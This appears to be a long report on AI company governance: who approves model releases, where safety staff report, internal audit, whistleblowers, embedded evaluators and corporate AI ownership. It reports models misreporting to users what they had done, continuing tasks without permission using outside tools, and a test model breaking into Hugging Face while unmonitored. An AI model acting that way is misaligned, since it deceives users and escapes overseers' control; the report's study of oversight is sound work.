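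OpenAI used "we" throughout its explanation and did not name the person who approved the launch. It also did not publish an estimate of what a delay would have cost or how much harm the update did. A week's delay would presumably have cost little, since the update was routine and people were already using the product. OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. Expert testers will have a stronger argument for stopping a launch under this promise, but they still cannot block one themselves.

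### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained on September 28 why the company had canceled the launch.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

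Jain had better evidence than the testers of the GPT-4o update, who had a feeling that something was off. Jain's team could point to lower results than those of a model OpenAI had already judged good enough to release. This made the problem easier to explain to a commercial leader, who would otherwise have had to take the safety staff's word for it.

OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or a designee would make it, but the framework does not track dishonesty as a danger in itself, so the company may have used a different procedure. Jain, the head of safety, gave the public explanation, but that does not prove that Jain made the final decision.

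OpenAI gave up the October launch and whatever the model would have earned, an amount it has not published. The loss may have been modest, because the company said it would focus on making later, more capable models safer, and canceling a model loses less money when a better one is on the way. Canceling a model would be harder if customers had already been using it for months or if a rival had just overtaken the company.

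OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it signed the White House accord the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. The case shows that safety tests can stop a major launch at OpenAI shortly before its planned date, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so when the company is under less scrutiny.

### Where the procedures break down

A company often chooses a launch date before the tests are finished. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party for the original GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe, and had squeezed the main safety tests into a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Its current framework sets no minimum time for testing. OpenAI did drop its planned date for GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after the tests had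 produced a clear result. Someone who asks for more time because tests are unfinished has no such result to cite.

A developer can also rewrite its thresholds and rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides, subject to the board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it harder for an executive at Anthropic to move a threshold that a new model is about to cross.

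A company can loosen a safety standard shortly before releasing a model that must meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. The argument is reasonable, but making it so close to the release made it less convincing.

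Rewriting a framework can also make it stricter. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. At that level, it was supposed to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, it decided that Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes much tighter controls and says that the company would revise the framework. Some of Astra's training continued under the new controls while much of the other work remained paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI was therefore working out what its most serious threshold required after a model had come close to it, which is a bad time to do so even with good intentions.

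Employees and automated systems use a model long before anyone decides whether to release it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so even a perfect release procedure would not have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

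OpenAI has since given its staff a stronger right to stop internal work than the Safety Advisory Group has to stop a launch. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a release decision, by contrast, the chief executive may go ahead despite uncertainty. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of identifying an internal model as significantly riskier, by which time employees may have been using the model for weeks.

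The person who decides whether to release a model may also benefit personally from the launch. Amodei and Kaplan both own large stakes in Anthropic. Requiring both to approve a model protects the company against one person's misjudgment, but less well against an incentive they share. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but a chief executive's reputation and job security depend heavily on the company's success. Neither company's procedure requires approval from an executive whose income and career do not depend on its growth, and such an executive would be hard to find.

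### The case for a single accountable decider

There are good reasons to let one person decide, even though these problems might suggest giving more people a veto. Schuett's warning about shared responsibility applies to vetoes too, because when a launch needs six signatures, all six people may sign carelessly. If one executive decides, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss.

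A single decision-maker can also weigh all the consequences. A safety chief with a veto will get most of the blame for a disaster and little of the credit for a useful product, and so may be too cautious. Delaying a release can do harm too, for example if the new model would help hospitals find flaws in their software before attackers do. The chief executive hears from both safety and commercial staff and has to answer for commercial losses as well as harm. In an emergency, one person can withdraw a model faster than a committee can meet.

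However, this argument depends on people knowing who made the decision and what advice they received. OpenAI did not say who approved the release of the GPT-4o update or GPT-6.1 Astra. Its directors may know, and if they do, they can hold that person to account. The public cannot tell whether the same person made both decisions, or whether anyone who approved the first had to explain it before the second was made.

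A chief executive could keep the final say but write a note before each launch recording what the advisers recommended and explaining any difference between that and the final decision. The board would receive the note at the same time as the launch team. This would take a few hours per model. It would also make it awkward to overrule the safety staff just to meet a launch date, since the chief executive would have to put that reason in writing.

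## Where safety staff report and how their warnings reach the board

Chief executives can tell the board only about the warnings they receive. At a large developer, several managers may stand between the person who runs a test and the directors, and each decides whether to raise a concern with someone more senior. Who these managers are, and what other priorities they have, depends on where safety staff sit in the company's reporting structure.

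### Inside research, beside it or under the board

At the hypothetical developer, a tester found that a new model had written working code for an attack on a hospital's network. If the tester works in the research department, the engineers who trained the model sit nearby. The tester can try unfinished versions, ask why the model behaves as it does, and perhaps get the problem fixed before anybody writes a report. But the manager who sets the tester's workload and bonus also wants the model finished, and can call the result preliminary until after the launch.

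In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

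An executive in Glaese's position can order researchers to change a training run, whereas a separate safety chief would have to ask. But that executive can also settle conflicts between safety and research progress without the chief executive learning of them. Under the European Commission's code, a company's system is presumed adequate if, among other things, the executive who monitors severe risks does not also run research. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would need someone else to monitor those risks or a different arrangement that it could defend.

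A separate safety or risk executive, equal in rank to the product chief, protects testers from some of this pressure, because their careers no longer depend on somebody who has promised to deliver the model. But staff outside research have to ask for models, test records and explanations, and busy researchers may hand over a summary that leaves out the awkward details. The testers' technical knowledge also becomes outdated unless people keep moving over from research. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, which should help keep its knowledge current whether or not the team sits within research. A separate executive still works for the chief executive, who can overrule or replace them.

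A safety chief who reports directly to the board can warn directors without going through the chief executive. The safety chief might meet the directors alone every quarter, and the company might need the board's consent to dismiss the safety chief. But part-time directors cannot run a team from week to week, so the safety chief would still depend on executives for staff and computing power. Researchers may also become guarded around a colleague who reports on them to the board.

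A second route to the board can catch warnings that managers fail to pass on. Suppose a valid warning has to go through four managers, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The board then receives about 41% of valid warnings (0.8⁴). If the safety chief also has a direct line that carries half of all valid warnings, and the two routes fail independently, the board receives about 70%. In practice the routes would often fail together, for instance when nobody in the company recognizes the danger. Managers also filter out false alarms, and directors who received every worry would soon stop reading them. A company could therefore keep the ordinary chain of command and reserve the direct line for serious disagreements.

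### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report on August 17 and added the company's reply a day later. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical dangers and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety.

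In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are each responsible for a particular danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a Preparedness team, and the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. The motive is also unclear. Constantin wrote that the company regarded the change as streamlining before a share listing, but the company's statement did not mention one.

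Having someone compare the dangers with one another matters more than the team's name. Suppose a model falls just short of the High threshold in both biology and hacking, but is unexpectedly good at improving itself. Each specialist could honestly report an acceptable result, and someone would still need to notice that the model might soon cross the biology and hacking thresholds. Constantin argued that no single team had an overview of all the dangers anymore. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, and that its Safety Advisory Group receives results on every danger the framework covers.

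The specialists may understand the models better now that they work within other teams. But if the July structure still applies, their warnings pass through Jain and Glaese before they reach the chief executive. OpenAI did not publicly name Jain as the executive responsible for this work until it disputed the article, so before then outsiders would not have known whom to ask. Jain did have some power in this position. Six weeks later, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, and Jain explained why.

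### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a group outside the safety chief's control that would check whether the company manages risk properly. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Directors are responsible for overseeing risk, but outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information.
2. Executives may tell the directors what they think the directors want to hear.
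3. The company's risk assessments probably contain mistakes. The methods are new, and the people who test a model are often the ones who built it and want to release it.
4. The company will miss some of these mistakes unless somebody deliberately looks for them.
5. Auditors who are independent of senior management can find mistakes and report them to the board.

On this view, the risk chief estimates how large a danger is, and the audit chief tells directors how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett thinks this is necessary because a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

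The first four premises are hard to dispute, and OpenAI's 2023 crisis shows how badly things can go when directors do not trust what the chief executive tells them. The fifth is less secure. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and recommends using outside auditors as well. An audit chief who hopes to become finance chief has a reason to go easy on senior managers. The argument also needs a further premise, that directors will act on what they hear.

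One objection to using internal audit is that auditors would not understand the technology. Internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, few people know both auditing and AI, and no established method existed for auditing a frontier developer when Schuett was writing. The proposed remedy is to train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. This may take years, but much useful audit work needs little technical skill. An auditor with no training in machine learning can check whether staff finished every planned test, whether the safety chief signed before or after the launch, and who changed a threshold, but could not judge whether a model was hiding what it could do.

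Another objection is that audits slow the work. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. The delay might have benefited the public and even the company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, which shows that haste can be expensive. But the example is weak support for internal audit, because auditors who review risk management would not normally check the answers in a product demonstration. A better reply is that auditors can examine the testing process between launches, when correcting a flaw is less likely to delay a model.

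Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, perhaps partly because well-run companies spend more on auditing. Directors can receive too much reassurance from too many sources, a problem known as assurance fatigue, so Schuett wants internal and external checkers to coordinate their work.

In 2024 there was no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function for these risks. The internal checking teams that companies promised in the White House accord could take on that function if executives do not control who leads them or what they examine.

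### How staff can raise an alarm

Schuett suggests that auditors could also protect whistleblowers. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for saying that a model had begun to seek power, an auditor could take the case to the directors without sensitive details leaving the company. Auditors do not usually do this, and the engineer would have to trust that they were as independent in practice as they were on the organization chart.

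California's SB 53 gives safety staff some protection whether or not their company has auditors. The law requires developers to pass anonymous reports to directors and forbids retaliation against safety staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the protection covers mainly catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. An expert who warned that a chatbot flattered its users too much would probably have to rely on other employment laws.

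In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a policy against retaliation. Staff could take complaints about the officer to the board. This was necessary because the officer was also the chief science officer and might have been involved in the decision being reported.

OpenAI's staff had some reason to be cautious about raising concerns. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after *Vox* reported them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, later said he had sent directors a memo about poor security and the company had cited it when dismissing him. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his concerns. By his account,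 the company also objected to his sharing a document with outside researchers. A similar dispute about outside contacts followed in 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. They gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these bodies because they believed them to be responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

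Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak and colleagues, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while it was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni was working with people at other companies on joint safety commitments. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with directors and senior executives, and consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

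In Wang's case, an executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. Wang asked the IT staff to remove the access when it was no longer needed, but they did not. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied giving a news outlet information about OpenAI's research, and said the company had never asked them about a rumor involving a memo to the board.

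OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but did not say what each person had done. Korbak wrote on X that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

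Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to make a model safer. The three have an interest in presenting their conduct well, and an employer may have legal reasons not to discuss individual cases. But directors could investigate the central disagreement. OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues said the company had treated the same conduct as normal a month earlier. The safety committee could compare the dates of the policies with the dates of the messages and ask Balesni's managers what they had approved. OpenAI has not said whether the committee did any of this.

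SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if some of those conversations contained warnings, because it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Balesni's discussions with directors and executives would more easily qualify for protection, provided they concerned a danger the law covers.

The letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. There is no public measure of how many now keep quiet, but being unsure which conversations could get them fired is enough to make employees more cautious, regardless of who was right about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The company could also require its safety committee to review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect. This would delay some justified dismissals by a few days,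 but it would give the employee a hearing before people who do not work for the chief executive.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The letter also urged OpenAI to keep a promise Sam Altman made on September 12, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had used outside testers before, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) it described giving them early and final versions of its o3 model. Testers with that access can learn what a model does, but evaluators inside the company can also examine how the staff reached their conclusions.

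On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
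| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives its staff an unusually clear route to the board. They can take disagreements about access or redactions to their contact, then to the executives, and then to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. They can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only employees use. But the committee will receive the complete findings, so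 executives cannot use confidentiality to withhold unfavorable findings from the directors.

The committee will still learn only what the evaluators find. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce wrote that the arrangement was not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it will publish which requests OpenAI granted and refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

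This restriction matters most for warnings that are likely to get lost in the ordinary chain of command. A tester whose manager has dismissed a result will hesitate to discuss it with an outsider if the company has to know about the conversation first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is partly reasonable, because a casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

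OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation yet existed, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix any problems before evaluators published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about who ignored a warning. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

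### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside evaluator can also find that a company's own report sounds more confident than its evidence allows. In a Risk Report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the increase at less than double. The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

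*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell how close to two that guess was or how uncertain.

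In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it was not conceding that the August report was wrong.

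Anthropic's directors and trustees receive Risk Reports after the executives have approved them. The company has not said whether the directors and trustees saw the more doubtful private wording in August. They needed it more than the public did, because they could have asked what the company would do if the true figure were slightly above two.

The November assessment had better terms than an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not and removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October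 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company worried about a race, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

A developer can end a pilot, refuse a request for data or choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. On November 30 Dario Amodei called for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Deutscher reports that Amodei also wants a federal agency, or an organization with a government license, to check the companies' own monitoring. The risk of losing its license would give an evaluator a reason to report bad news, even if the developer never hired it again.

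## Who owns AI risk in companies that buy and use AI

When a bank buys an AI system, only the bank decides who approves each use, who accepts the risk that remains after the safeguards, and who can switch the system off, even though it has no evaluators at the developer.

Companies have mostly given responsibility for AI to executives who already ran a related area. According to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a report by the British standards body BSI, responsibility may stay with the head of IT where that person is already powerful, or move to a chief data and AI officer where the data team has more influence.

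### Five common arrangements

The table shows where the three powers most naturally fall when a company names an owner for AI but writes no detailed rules.

| Owner | Approves a use | Accepts the remaining risk | Can switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The chief executive for large projects, other managers for the rest | The chief executive | The chief executive, through the IT staff |
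| Chief AI officer | The chief AI officer, who in some companies only advises | Unclear, unless the head of the business using the system signs for it | The chief AI officer if the job includes a veto, otherwise the IT staff |
| Chief information officer | The chief information officer, often by approving the purchase | Often the same person | The chief information officer's own staff |
| Cross-functional council | The members together | Nobody in particular, unless one member signs | The council, once it has met |
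| Business unit | The head of the unit | The head of the unit | The head of the unit, if the IT staff have provided the controls |

In a 2025 BSI survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. A chief executive can weigh sales against harm and overrule everyone else, but cannot examine each of the dozens of AI systems a large company may run. The chief executive will probably approve the budget and leave decisions about individual systems, such as whether a chatbot may discuss mortgages, to somebody more junior.

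A chief AI officer is an executive in charge of a company's use of AI. HSBC announced its first in March 2026, and Deloitte's British firm followed in June. Companies typically create the post to speed up adoption, direct projects and manage the AI budget, which makes many chief AI officers closer to commercial leaders than their title suggests. If they are judged by how many projects go live, they have much the same conflict of interest as a product chief with a launch date, and someone else should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

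The chief information officer runs the company's computer systems and employs the people who can disconnect an AI tool. This officer can judge whether the tool is secure and reliable, but may know little about what makes good mortgage advice. Other companies have added AI to the duties of a chief technology, data or risk officer. The drug company Moderna gave it to an executive who runs both IT and human resources.

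A council brings in people who would notice different problems. Lopez, in an August 2026 article for the insurance broker Gallagher, lists possible members from legal, compliance, information security, privacy, technology, internal audit, procurement, human resources and the business units. But each member may assume another has checked, a drawback Schuett saw in shared responsibility. Internal auditors who vote on the council also lose some of the independence they need to review its decisions later.

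Heads of business units know their customers and can see how an AI system affects them. Making them responsible also fits the three lines model, in which the people who run the business own its risks. But they are also responsible for earning revenue, which can conflict with managing those risks. Ten units could also each buy a tool built on the same flawed model without anyone noticing that the tools share it.

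BSI found little evidence that any of these arrangements consistently works better or prevents more failures than the others. A company therefore has good reason to worry less about the owner's title than about empty or vague cells in its own version of the table.

### Why surveys disagree about who is in charge

In 2026, several organizations studied who runs AI in ordinary companies. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) surveyed chief executives and directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer ran two smaller polls, which Gerut (2026) reported in *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* and, four months later, in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) covers purchasing, and IBM (2026) asked about chief AI officers. The academic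 study *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) mapped formal AI roles in 351 organizations.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 351 chief executives and 274 directors | Who should be accountable for strategic AI decisions, and who actually makes them | 47% of chief executives and 39% of directors said the chief executive leads in practice; under 10% of each group wanted a chief AI officer to lead |
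| Pearl Meyer, February–March | 108 executives and directors | Who is responsible for leading AI | 90% of directors named top executives and their direct reports; executives split four ways |
| Pearl Meyer, May–June | 116 directors, executives and senior managers | Whether it is consistently clear who decides on AI | Yes, said 34% of top executives, 53% of directors and 57% of managers below them |
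| Schellman | Number not given in its article | Who decides on buying and adopting AI | Chief information officer or head of IT, 42%; chief data or AI officer, 16%; chief executive, 10% |
| IBM | 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 countries and territories | Whether the organization has a chief AI officer | 76%, up from 26% in 2025 |
| *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* | Senior managers at 351 organizations | Which AI roles exist and what authority they have | Between 0% and 18% had a chief AI officer, depending on the region; 58 of 285 said their most senior AI role could approve or veto a system |

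These answers conflict mainly because strategy, purchasing and liability are different things. In a single company, the chief executive might set the AI strategy, the chief information officer might buy the tools, and the head of retail might answer for the results. All three could truthfully claim to own AI, depending on the question. BCG combined two of these meanings in one question, asking who should be "ultimately accountable" for strategic decisions and who "actually sets" them. Both groups favored the executive team for accountability, while many said the chief executive led in practice, and a company can have both arrangements at once.

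Pearl Meyer's first poll exaggerates the split between directors and executives for a similar reason. Among executives, 32% named the top team as a group, 22% the level below it, 27% individual business leaders and 17% the heads of functions such as finance. The directors' most popular answer covered both the top team and its direct reports, so the fairest comparison is probably 90% of directors with 54% of executives (the first two groups combined), which is still a large gap. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer thought executives worried less about ownership because so many of them had some part in AI, but that directors could take this to mean nobody was in charge.

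The later poll suggests that executives do have trouble with ownership. Top executives, who presumably deal with the disputed cases, were the least likely to find it clear who decides. But the poll had only 116 respondents. If they were split evenly among directors, chief executives, other top executives and managers, each group had about 29 people, and chance alone could easily move a group's result by 18 percentage points.

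Survey results differ most on how common chief AI officers are. The regional figures in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* imply that about 11% of its organizations had one, compared with 76% in IBM's survey. The academic study included many small organizations, with 45% employing fewer than 250 people, and its researchers found respondents through web searches, job sites and referrals. IBM surveyed chief executives, who may count colleagues holding the title alongside another job, and it sells AI services to companies like theirs. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for companies in general, but IBM's suggests that the title is spreading among companies whose leaders answer its surveys.

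The figures on authority matter more than the number of titles. Only 20% of respondents to that question said their most senior AI role could approve or veto a system, while 40% called it influential but advisory and 14% called it symbolic. Another question found that 28% were not sure whom this person or committee reported to. A senior manager who doesn't know that would also struggle to get an urgent warning to the right person. These figures are rough, because the study's own groupings imply that about 137 of the 351 organizations had no formal AI role, which leaves about 214, yet 285 answered.

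Schellman found that in most organizations the executive who decides whether to buy an AI tool is also accountable if it goes wrong. The firm, which sells compliance assessments, considers this dangerous because buyers have a reason to rate their own purchases as low-risk. A buyer who will be blamed for failures should choose more carefully, but once the tool is in use, admitting a problem means admitting a bad purchase. Schellman would keep one accountable executive but have security, legal, compliance and the business units contribute to the assessment. A company could go further and let someone other than the buyer decide whether to keep using the tool. The published figures don't show how many companies do this.

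### What boards of ordinary companies oversee

Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, examined the 2025 proxy statements that the very large American companies in the S&P 100 sent to stockholders before their annual meetings. In these statements, 54% of the companies disclosed that their board oversaw AI. About 34% of all the companies assigned this oversight to a committee, most often the audit or technology committee, and about 20% left it with the full board.

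EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) reports that, among 80 of the Fortune 100 companies, the audit committee oversaw AI at 21% and another committee did so at 25%, with some companies using both. Most boards would have to create a technology committee before assigning AI oversight to it. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021.

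Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) identified board oversight of AI at 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8%. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found such oversight at around seven in ten large European companies.

Disclosure is an imperfect guide to what companies do. Castro and colleagues found that about 21% of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, disclosed an AI policy. But EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 98% said their company had one (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Many companies evidently have policies they do not publish. Having a policy may not constrain a company much, because 47% of the same respondents said their company had bypassed its AI governance to meet a deployment deadline.

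Companies also divide AI oversight differently. Citigroup's technology committee reviews management's policies and standards for generative AI. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps the main responsibility and delegates parts to three committees, including one for classified programs. Meta, which develops AI as well as using it, assigned AI to a committee on privacy and product compliance rather than one devoted to model safety.

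An audit committee oversees the company's accounts and internal controls, and it can judge whether people followed the rules for AI. Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* suggests that the committee ask for a list of every AI system in use, including those hidden inside suppliers' software. The committee can check whether each system has an owner, whether someone approved it before launch, and whether the company's public claims about it are true. It could find bypassed approvals like those in EY's survey by comparing approval dates with launch dates.

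An audit committee will find it much harder to judge whether a system should do a particular job at all. A bank's directors may know that its chatbot was tested and still not know how many misled customers are acceptable, or whether a sales target encourages bad advice. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, proposes that the audit committee oversee assurance and accurate disclosure, and that the risk committee oversee controls and the acceptable level of risk. PwC assigns oversight of incentives to the compensation committee. This division uses each committee's knowledge, but the full board then has to combine their work.

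Audit committees are also busy, and at 78% of the companies EY studied they already oversaw cybersecurity. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reports that other committees tend to describe their AI work more fully and more often write it into their charters. Only 8% of the companies named a manager who briefs directors on AI, compared with 89% for cybersecurity. Directors at the other companies may know who briefs them on AI, but investors can't tell whether that person is responsible for safety or for sales.

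Boards pay particularly little attention to purchased AI. In Schellman's survey, 54% of organizations regularly reported on AI governance to their board or an equivalent body, but only 36% of boards regularly discussed AI from outside suppliers. Directors also do not always urge caution. About 60% of the chief executives in BCG's survey thought their boards were rushing AI, and directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think the company was moving too slowly. EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season* (2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with a background in AI rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. This may help if those directors know how AI systems fail as well as how to sell them.

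### A bank's customer service agent

Suppose a bank puts an AI agent in its app to answer customers' questions. The technology chief bought it, the sales chief set its targets, and the legal department approved the contract. A customer who has missed two credit card payments asks for help. The agent recommends a loan secured on the customer's home without mentioning that the customer could lose the home or that the bank has a hardship program. Several hundred people get similar advice before a newspaper finds out.

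| Who | What they checked | What they should have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Technology chief | Security, reliability and whether the agent quoted the right interest rates | Nobody had tested it on customers in financial trouble |
| Sales chief | The share of conversations that led to a loan application | The target rewarded recommending loans to people who should not borrow |
| Legal department | Price, data protection and the supplier's liability | The contract described a tool for answering questions, but the bank was using it to give advice |
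| Risk and compliance staff | Nothing, because nobody told them about the target | The agent's job had changed and needed a new approval |
| Call center manager | Waiting times | Complaints were coming mostly from customers behind on their payments |
| Internal auditors | Whether the agent had a signed approval | The approval was older than the sales target |
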